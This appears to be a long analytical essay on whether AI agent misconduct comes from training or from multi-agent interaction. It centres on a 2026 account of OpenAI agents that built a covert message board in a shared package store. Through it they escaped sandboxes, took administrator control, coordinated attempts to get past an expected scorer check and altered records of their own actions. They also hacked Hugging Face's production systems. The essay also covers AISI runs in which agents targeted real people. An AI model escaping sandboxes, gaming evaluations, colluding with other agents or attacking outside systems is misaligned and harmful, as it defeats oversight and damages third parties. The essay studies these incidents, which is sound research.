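If training is the cause, different models should behave differently given the same task and access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally produced some evidence on this in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm and cannot yet say how far the agent took the situation to be real. A second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more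 examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Permissions can't explain this difference, because every model had open internet access. It supports the training view, but with reservations. A weaker model may have the same habits but lack the skill to act on them. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public offers of collaboration, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

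In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and AISI thinks this makes models more likely to overstep. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the behaviour doesn't seem to require an impossible task. AISI adds that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because testers had assumed that safety-trained models didn't need to be told.

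In September 2026, AISI (2026) reported that in simulations OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models did. Better training has evidently not removed the behaviour automatically.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has collected cases more widely. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR (2026) scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). Both were present in 25 of the 44. METR began the list for a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incidents came from all the major developers.

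A badly designed reward at one company would not produce incidents at its competitors. A shared training method could, but so could shared working conditions, since all these companies give agents difficult tasks and broad access. The list also doesn't include the total number of runs, and forty-four incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs but much less so in a hundred million. The scores depend on someone judging what an agent did "knowingly", usually by reading its chain of thought.

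### The same task without the group

OpenAI could test the training view by giving the research prototype one of the 198 unsolved tasks and a package store that no other agent can write to. If the view is right, the prototype should probe its surroundings about as often as an agent that shares the store with a thousand others. If the lone agent probes much less often, the group did more than multiply an existing habit, and $p$ in the formula at the start of this section would depend on what the other agents were doing.

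Nobody appears to have published this comparison. OpenAI's test after the incident varied the harness and the prompt, and its report does not describe a test that varied which other agents an agent worked with. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI, which is very little time for new experiments.

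The closest case to a lone agent with an impossible task occurred during OpenAI's training on 8 May 2026, four days before the first post on the message board. A spreadsheet task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package store. An agent can therefore start probing without a message board to read. But this is one case out of an enormous number of attempts, so it does not provide a rate to compare with that of the July agents.

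Those agents' later behaviour is harder to describe as one repeated habit. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent several days on coordinated work to get the scorer to accept it. A single persistent agent might have found the cheat, but the later work passed from one agent to another, and no single agent's habits obviously account for it.

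The research prototype was still in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI's review found that training had reinforced improvised communication, so some of what the agents learned from one another may now be in the model's parameters. A copy working alone could then show a habit that first arose in a group, which would complicate even a careful comparison. To separate habits that came from the group from those the model would have developed anyway, a developer would have to train a second model without the board and compare the two models. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for experiments of this kind, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and observe what changes. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July and moved its saved versions into restricted storage, so nobody can run the comparison on that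 model without the company's agreement.

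## The view that the behaviour arises between agents

If OpenAI's agents had each used a package store that no other agent could write to, they would have had no notes to read and nobody to share work with. People who attribute the behaviour to interaction between agents expect this change to matter a great deal. The fullest statement of their case is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, so the risks it covers should depend on there being several.

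### Failures that take at least two agents

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach an outcome that could be made better for some of them without making it worse for the others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between pricing programs that should compete. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the same foundation in August 2026, Anderson treats OpenAI's message board as collusion because the company had meant its agents to work independently.

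Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in a small driving experiment. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2. Each model had followed its own rule correctly. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often real agents clash.

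The report also lists seven conditions that make failures more likely. Agents may lack information that others hold, or be unable to make promises that others trust. Competition may favour agents with undesirable behaviour. A small change in who communicates with whom may alter a whole network, and agents that adapt to one another may set off runaway feedback loops. Groups also give attackers new ways to attack. The last condition is emergent agency, in which a group acquires an ability or a goal that its members lack, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build.

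Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a goal whenever this helps to predict what it will do. A group of agents can have a goal in this sense without having a mind of its own. They admit that their discussion of emergent agency is speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

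Reid and colleagues consider a friendlier setting, in which one organisation controls every agent. In one of their invented examples, a retailer scores one agent on keeping products in stock and another on keeping little money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks everything as critical, and the cash agent starts requiring an executive's approval above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. This evasion would not have happened without the cash agent's countermeasures, but somebody who saw only the last step might conclude that the stock agent had a habit of evading controls. A supporter of the training view could fairly answer that a well-trained agent would not have split the orders whatever the other agent did.

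Three papers from 2026 make this case with different strength. *Institutional AI* argues that many failures would remain even if every model behaved as its developers intended. *Agentic Microphysics* adds that designers choose the rules by which agents interact, and so could make those rules safer. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, goes further and claims that the arrangement of the agents determines safety, while the choice of model affects only how strong the effects are.

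Their own results don't support so strong a claim, because the behaviour evidently depends on the model as well as on how the agents are arranged. They had groups of agents judge made-up credit applications. In one arrangement, four agents voted separately and a fifth combined the votes. With a small Llama model, this group approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all of the others. With a much larger Llama model, it approved 75% of the low scorers and 90% of the high scorers, so it could still tell them apart.

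### Traces in shared state

Suppose several coding agents share a folder of build settings. One agent, whose build keeps failing because of a slow test, saves a copy of the settings with the test switched off and names it `settings-working`. The next agent with a failing build sees the name and uses the file. By the end of the week, most builds skip the test. None of the agents sent a message, and none of them decided that the team should stop running the test.

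Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared medium. They first described it in termites building nests. Language-model agents are especially open to it because anything they read becomes part of the prompt. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues) describes an agent's effective program as whatever text the system assembles for it at each step. If that is right, an agent that edits a shared file partly reprograms every agent that later reads it.

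A trace has no effect unless another agent reads it, and small details can determine whether one does. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an environment with four agents, two of which hold complementary halves of a computation. Whether agents coordinated through the shared workspace depended on the model and on an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. One model coordinated in all 50 trials with the instruction, but in only 1 of 50 without it. An engineer could easily add or delete such a line without considering its effect on coordination.

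### Copies of one model

Suppose three agents review each code change, and each misses 10% of the serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault only once in a thousand times. But if they run on the same model, they may share a blind spot. Let $q$ be the chance that one reviewer misses a fault, and $c$ the chance that the three behave as a single reviewer. Then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = c\,q + (1-c)\,q^3$$

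With $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, all three reviewers miss about 5% of the faults, fifty times as many as the team would expect if the reviewers were independent. The team may not notice, because three approvals look like strong evidence. Using different models may not fully solve the problem, because models from different companies often share training data and methods, as Reid and colleagues point out.

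By itself this is a repeated fault rather than an emergent one. But similarity can also help agents interact. Two people who have to meet in a strange city but haven't agreed on a place may both try the main railway station. Similarly, copies of one model may look in the same folder or choose the same file name, and so find each other's notes. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same base model may be better at reasoning about one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that identifying a shared board does not explain how agents first converged on it. Shared habits are a plausible explanation, which researchers could test by mixing models from several companies.

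The same concern leads Anderson to recommend that a program monitoring agents run on a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family. Otherwise, whatever misleads the agents may mislead the monitor too.

### Output that becomes evidence

A monitoring agent notices that a website is slow and writes in the incident log that the database is probably overloaded. A second agent reads the log, postpones some database jobs and records that it has "reduced load on the overloaded database". A third agent copies the diagnosis into a summary. When the first agent reads the log again, it finds three entries that agree, all based on its own initial guess.

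All three entries rest on one clue. If that clue doubles the odds of an overload from 1:1 to 2:1, the probability is 67%. An agent that counts the entries as three independent clues doubles the odds three times, to 8:1, or 89%. Reid and colleagues call the tendency to go along with other agents conformity bias. They connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of many models to agree with whoever is speaking to them, and warn that a group can become confident of a claim that no member was initially confident of.

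Errors can also build up as text passes down a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and asked it factual questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment is better evidence about repeated rewriting than about groups, because one model did all the rewriting, and an agent revising its own text eight times might do the same damage.

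The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 involved a true feedback loop, although the programs were simpler than today's agents. Trading algorithms reacted to price changes that other algorithms had helped to cause, and the market lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found the fastest algorithms did not start the crash but contributed to it. The speed of these algorithms also left people very little time to intervene.

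Bajaj and colleagues report a related pattern among agents that decide in sequence. Later agents took the agreement of earlier ones as a sign of hidden insight, and groups built on large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time. But copies of one model would often agree even without influencing one another. The fairest test is to have each agent answer the same case separately, then count how many change their answer after reading the others' answers.

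### Division of labour

One agent can read customer records but has no internet access, another has internet access but cannot read the records, and both use the same folder for temporary files. Neither account has more access than its job requires, so a security review that examines accounts one at a time would approve both. Together, though, the agents can send customer records to anyone. To prevent this, a company has to work out what its agents can do in combination, which is much harder than checking each account.

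People have already exploited the same weakness deliberately. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave the tasks to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from its parts. People planned the division of work in that case, but OpenAI's agents divided much of their work themselves. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, one agent handed out 196 assignments across six lines of work, about a tenth of all assignments between agents.

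It is less clear how much this division of labour achieved. According to the website SmarterX, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The obvious alternative explanation is that a thousand agents simply do a thousand times as much work. Anderson cites an experiment by Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He argues that speed and combining discoveries matter more in real attacks than they did in this experiment. This is plausible, but he offers no measurement to support it.

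Dividing the work can also remove a safeguard. If one agent encrypts a company's backups and another deletes old encryption keys, each can stay within its role and the company can still end up with backups it cannot read. A single agent doing both jobs would be more likely to notice the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that when agents respect the boundaries of their roles, there may be no agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. It suggests telling agents about the system's safety goals and giving them authority to pursue them. This may well help, but an agent with authority to act outside its own task also has more room to do things that nobody wanted.

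### One changed threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behaviour can depend on small differences between its members. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each value.

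The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. If $F(r)$ is the number of people whose threshold is $r$ or lower, the number of rioters at each step is

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

Here $F(r) = r+1$ until everybody has joined, so the riot grows one person at a time to 100. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but $F(1)$ is now 1, so nobody else joins and the riot ends with one participant.

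The average threshold has moved from 49.50 to 49.51. If a researcher tested each person alone in an empty square, exactly one person from each crowd would break a window, so the tests would not distinguish the crowd that riots from the one that doesn't. Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what their group did. An observer might take the first crowd for a hundred radicals and the second for peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

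The example is artificial, because each person depends on exactly one predecessor. But Granovetter found similar jumps with more natural thresholds. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the riot stops at about 4 people when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everybody joins when it is 13.

An agent's threshold would be the number of others it has to see doing something before it is likely to do the same. Copies of one model would have similar thresholds, so chance could decide whether a behaviour spreads. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.2% chance of starting to cheat unprompted, and every agent joins once it sees three others cheating. On average, two agents start. In about two thirds of runs, no more than two agents cheat. In the rest, three or more start and all 1,000 end up cheating. A developer who ran the system once and saw two agents cheat would badly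 underestimate the risk.

Real agents don't see everything the others do, and they may stop behaving badly after they start. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* therefore compares the spread of bad behaviour to an epidemic in which those affected can recover. The experimental evidence on spread is mixed. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which one doctored image carried harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. Anderson cites 2026 work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to limit at present, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

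### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about machinery in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators didn't realise that coolant was escaping, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these faults was unremarkable, but nobody had prepared for them to happen together.

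Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. The other is tight coupling, in which one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop it. A system with both will eventually have an accident that no single part explains. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the structure of the system produces them, even though they may be rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Managers also face a dilemma, because complex interaction requires people on the spot to use judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

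Agents that share software have both properties to a considerable degree. A shared folder connects agents even when no diagram shows the link, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. *Institutional AI* points out that sparse connections between agents slow the spread of errors but also make it harder for agents to correct one another.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts answered that well-run organisations can manage dangerous and complicated technology. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power to find out what kept serious accidents so rare. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations. At busy times, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Several people check the same thing, crews train constantly, and officers reward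 sailors who report their own mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used near-accidents with American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories, and found more support for Perrow's.

Some of the carrier's methods transfer poorly to agents. Sailors remember last year's near miss, whereas an agent often starts each task with no record of the previous one. A second check is also worth less when a copy of the same model does it. But engineers, unlike admirals, can run the same group of agents a thousand times before using it, give each agent its own storage, and insert a delay before any deletion. Zhang, Qu and colleagues take this more optimistic view, arguing that engineers can design, govern and test groups of agents like other software. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses when a system's behaviour passes set limits, as when exchanges halted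 trading during the 2010 crash. Such a pause loosens the coupling even if nobody yet understands the interaction.

### Did anybody look?

A sceptic can object that people call behaviour "emergent" when they didn't look for it, and much of what happened in 2026 fits this complaint. Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual agent had. Anderson writes of the recent incidents that "None of this was unanticipated", and reports that OpenAI cleared away its agents' first message board without detecting it.

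Researchers have since reproduced parts of the behaviour in small experiments. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), half the agents had tasks they could not finish, and one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough to start the agents coordinating on it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that agents contacted others much more often after researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying the agents had been trained to collaborate. If one line can bring the behaviour out, a small test before July might well have revealed it, but nobody ran one. On this account, calling the behaviour "emergent" makes that omission seem unavoidable.

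The best answer is that a behaviour can be easy to find and still be emergent, as long as it disappears when the agents work alone. The message-board replication showed coordination by putting agents together. A test of one agent could not have shown agents answering one another. The same is true of the threshold model, where tests of individuals cannot distinguish the two crowds.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, in which researchers examined the agents individually first. They found that populations of agents can develop a shared bias even when no agent shows one individually. The objection that nobody checked the individual agents therefore doesn't apply to this result, although the experiment concerned social conventions, which are very different from an attack on another company's servers.

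This answer sets a higher standard for calling an incident emergent. Anyone who does so should be able to name the connection between agents that produced the behaviour and show that the behaviour stops when that connection is removed. The answer also doesn't excuse companies, because a company that can test its agents one at a time can usually test some of them together. In OpenAI's case, removing the first message board did not break the connection because, according to Anderson, the agents eventually set up another.

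## Can agents build an organisation nobody designed? The OpenAI message board of 2026

The agents' first message board grew out of a request for a missing file. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the board's early history. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, wrote the fullest account of what followed. It concentrates on 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a second board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

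### The first board

Many of OpenAI's research agents got their software packages from an internal store that ran on a program called Artifactory. The store let an agent in a closed sandbox install what it needed without contacting the public internet. But agents in different sandboxes shared the store, and many used the same login, so they could see what others wrote there.

According to OpenAI's table of events, agents first wrote a file to the store on 20 April. On 8 May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task accidentally left another file there while trying to reach the internet through the store. OpenAI doesn't describe either file as a message.

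The first known message dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking whoever read it to upload the file. On 13 May, other agents that were probing the store found notes like this one and began adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents the shared login to install packages, and leaving notes required no further access. The stray file of 8 May, by contrast, came from an attempt to get out of the sandbox.

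By 26 May, some agents had gone beyond that access by using a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store. The transcript of the agent OpenAI believes did this first shows it finding a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another. Over the following week, agents used the board to share commands, credentials and results.

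Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the store down. OpenAI investigated, took the store offline and replaced it on 6 July with one that contained no messages. It also withdrew the shared login and blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator control. Some staff had noticed the board by then, but the leaders who handled incidents had not understood its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

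The new store still let agents create entries that others could see. Deleting the messages also did not undo anything the research prototype had learned from them in training.

### A second board

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and let many of them run for days. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a secret string that proves the break-in. The agents ran in separate sandboxes.

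By about 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were leaving messages in the new store. Their message board stayed small. Around 23:00, an agent that did not know about it started another board, which became the main one. This agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible because the target program discarded the only output that the specified weakness could affect.

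The founding agent had discovered that it could create folders in the store with only the permissions it needed to install packages. It had also noticed traces of other agents' installations. A folder's name can hold a short text, so the agent created a folder and used the name to identify its task, describe the problem and ask for ideas. Other agents soon found it and replied by creating their own folders. They started the names with "zz" so the folders would appear first in their usual tool, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

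The founder's request was so terse that a human engineer might not have understood it. Greenblatt and his colleagues often saw agents understand such messages immediately, possibly because many of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The founder seems to have misread what was happening. It concluded in its chain of thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own message had prompted them.

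After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Growth then slowed, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. The board became much larger as OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Agents used roughly 37,000 of these to share information or ideas, and 19,000 to ask questions or make requests. They sent each file by splitting it across hundreds or thousands of folder names.

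Even so, only a small minority of the agents took part, at most 6% if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most participants ran on the research prototype, but about one in ten transcripts in the investigators' main set came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

### The founder's successor

In the first hours, the agents used the board mostly to work on valid solutions, although OpenAI had not meant them to help one another. They also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. These flags would have received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag that had not come from the specified weakness. By 10 July, most of the messages were about ways to get past the check they expected.

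On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and permission to use much more computation before it had to stop. No engineer had arranged a handover, but the new agent asked the founder for its notes. The founder decided that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a compressed file of its findings. After reading them, the new agent noted that it did not need to inspect one set of source code, because the founder had already done so.

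The successor soon began assigning work. One project aimed to replace the target programs with easier ones, another to find out how the scorer worked, and a third to alter the records of the agents' own actions. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. The investigators checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work passed down from the successor. The sample is too small to give a precise number, but the true share is plausibly between 17% and 48%, or about 200 to 580 of the 1,200 agents, which supports the claim that the successor organised hundreds of them.

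Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss". The chains of delegation fit this description, but the successor's position was weaker than a boss's. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July and only about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. It could not dismiss an agent or force one to do anything. Its assignments worked only because other agents treated them as instructions, and they may have done so because OpenAI had trained the prototype to collaborate. The arrangement was probably closer to a volunteer software project, where somebody coordinates as long as others go along with it, than to a company.

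### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The board's first administrative problem was crowding. By the evening of 9 July, the list of folder names took up 14 megabytes, and agents had to search it for replies. One agent made a folder as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, a second agent had the same problem and invented the mailbox again, apparently without knowing about the first. A few minutes later, it tried to leave a message in a colleague's mailbox, found that the colleague didn't have one, and went back to the main list.

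The colleague started using the second agent's mailbox about five hours later, and eventually made its own. About three hours after that, another agent opened a mailbox. Within seven minutes, an agent inspected it, decided to follow the new convention and created one too. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

The double invention may be evidence about the model more than the group, since two copies of one model could easily respond to an overcrowded list in the same way. The copying is better evidence of a group process, because the agent that copied the idea had to see another agent's mailbox first. It would probably not have made one at that moment if it had been working alone.

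Agents also got in one another's way when they changed shared files, so they developed a small vocabulary: HOLD was a request to leave something alone, VETO blocked a proposal, and the "owner" was the agent in charge of a file or project. In one team, a shared file that only its owner was supposed to write to disappeared, and the owner stopped answering. A teammate that had a copy weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. Another agent had waited before stepping in, and the teammate followed that example. It announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

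In other cases the rules achieved little. One agent said it would take a risky step unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody answered in time, and it went ahead. Another agent observed that many others were ignoring a hold. A third found that somebody had changed its files despite its hold, so a job it had prepared would run the wrong code. Holds were only text, like the code freeze in Replit's prompt, and agents could ignore them.

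Agents could also post under each other's names. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. Each signer kept one number secret, its private key, and published a second number, its public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a particular message, but anyone can use the public key to check it.

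The first agent published its key at 07:33, and 18 more did so within two and a half hours. Together the 19 agents signed 429 messages that day. The scheme could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder had been honest about its name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Nobody designed these conventions for the board, but like the farmer and guard roles in Project Sid, they may come from the training data. Engineers use mailboxes, file owners and signed messages every day, and write about them at length.

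### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments put the agent's own task at risk. For example, an agent might shut down its target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Other agents left small programs running that could report to the board on the scoring process after the agents had stopped.

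The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such work. A simple calculation shows why a group might gain from it. Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of passing its own task, and the experiment is certain to end its run. If the result would raise the chance of each of $N$ other agents by $d$, the expected change in the number of passes is

$$Nd - p$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $N = 400$, the group gains if the experiment improves every other agent's chance by more than one in 8,000. For an agent working alone, $N$ is zero and the experiment can only do harm. The recruiters looked mainly for agents that had almost used up their budgets. They also told some agents that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject them anyway. In both cases $p$ would be close to zero.

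One agent promised to take part in the experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent eventually agreed in its chain of thought, but it is unclear whether it went through with the experiment. The agent that had first proposed leaving reporting programs behind removed its own shortly before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

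Some of the losses were real. On 9 July, an agent volunteered to try an action that might reset its container, the closed-off environment it ran in. It promised to report back but was not heard from again. Within about ten minutes, other agents had declared the loss permanent and warned against repeating the test.

In the most successful of these experiments, early on 11 July, several agents helped a volunteer prepare a reporting program, which later sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later volunteers used this new information to improve their own programs. But by 13 July the agents still had no general method for getting past the scorer. In terms of the formula, they were giving up their own chances for a $d$ that turned out to be close to zero.

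### Wrong theories about resets

From 9 July, some containers reset, and nobody on the board knew why. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its memory of recent steps. The agents took a strong interest in resets because they hoped one might also load one of the easier target programs they had built.

One early theory was that a shortage of computer memory caused the resets. It lost support after agents that had been using little memory reported resets too. Another agent inferred a regular schedule from very few cases, predicted a wave of resets for 20:20 and told a team to prepare for it. No wave came, and other agents quickly rejected the theory. The large waves around midnight on 10 July then surprised the agents. A different agent treated the interval between those waves as a pattern and persuaded others to hurry their experiments before the next wave, which came much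 later than the agent had predicted.

The agents did correct some of these errors. They could see when a prediction that gave a specific time turned out to be wrong, and agents with contrary evidence reported it. One agent eventually built an automatic monitor that posted a regular signal from its container, so that a break in the signal would show exactly when a reset had occurred. Greenblatt and his colleagues believe this worked, although it revealed only a minor detail.

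The belief that the scorer would read transcripts was harder to correct. An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not report whether a calculated flag had passed. New agents learned of the supposed check from board messages that presented it as fact. The agents did not discover the mistake over five days and tens of thousands of messages.

### How the attack on Hugging Face grew

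On the morning of 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information, and asked on the board whether any agent had credentials for the site. The successor gave this search little priority, but some agents took it up. The next morning one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed online and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, but Greenblatt and his colleagues mention two.

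Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some joined only briefly. At about 16:00, a different agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and became one of the attack's main coordinators. That afternoon, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. Most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer.

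According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a set of machines that operate as one system). They also obtained production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to a private Hugging Face code repository, but it never went into the company's software.

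The attack also affected other companies. Agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They also stored material on another service, in the account of a user whose login details had leaked. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know the cause, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had not found the information they were looking for about the scorer.

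The board outlasted the agents that had built it. After 13 July, a later group of agents discovered it and also began signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator control. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. On 20 July, the company disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

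### Which achievements needed the group

Greenblatt and his colleagues claim that the group reached milestones beyond the reach of a single agent of similar ability, but they write that it is hard to know how difficult those milestones were without further experiments. They also found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They relied on AI agents to read most of the evidence, and those agents may have exaggerated how well the group worked together.

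Their strongest case is the experiments that ended an agent's run. An agent that has stopped cannot use what its experiment discovered, so another agent has to. This follows from the set-up and doesn't depend on any measurement. But it doesn't require 1,200 agents or a coordinator. A series of agents working one at a time could do the same if each read the previous one's notes. The handover from the founder to its successor also needed only such notes. Both cases show that shared state can preserve knowledge after a run ends, which is a weaker claim than that the organisation made the agents more capable.

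OpenAI could separate the two by comparing equal-sized groups of agents. Agents in one group would have a shared notebook but no way to address one another, and those in the other would have the full board. If the notebook group did as well, the assignments, recruiters and vetoes added little.

The mailboxes, holds and signatures are the clearest emergent behaviour in the episode, because an agent working alone has nobody to exchange messages with or to impersonate. But they solved problems the group itself had created, such as an overcrowded list and conflicting edits, so they are poor evidence that the group was better than its members at anything else.

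It is less clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face required the group. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first flaw, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to one instance of the research prototype. This suggests a sufficiently persistent agent might have got in alone. But the investigators credit a different agent with running the first commands on Hugging Face's production systems, and the search for credentials began with the founder's question. On their account, at least three agents made important contributions.

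The group probably made the attack faster. About eleven hours passed between the first disclosure of data and the first commands on the production systems. If 300 agents had spent all that time on separate work, one agent would have needed about four and a half months to do the same. The real saving must have been much smaller, because agents joined at different times and often duplicated one another's work, as the successor complained. Speed still matters, because a slower attack gives defenders more time to notice it and close the gap.

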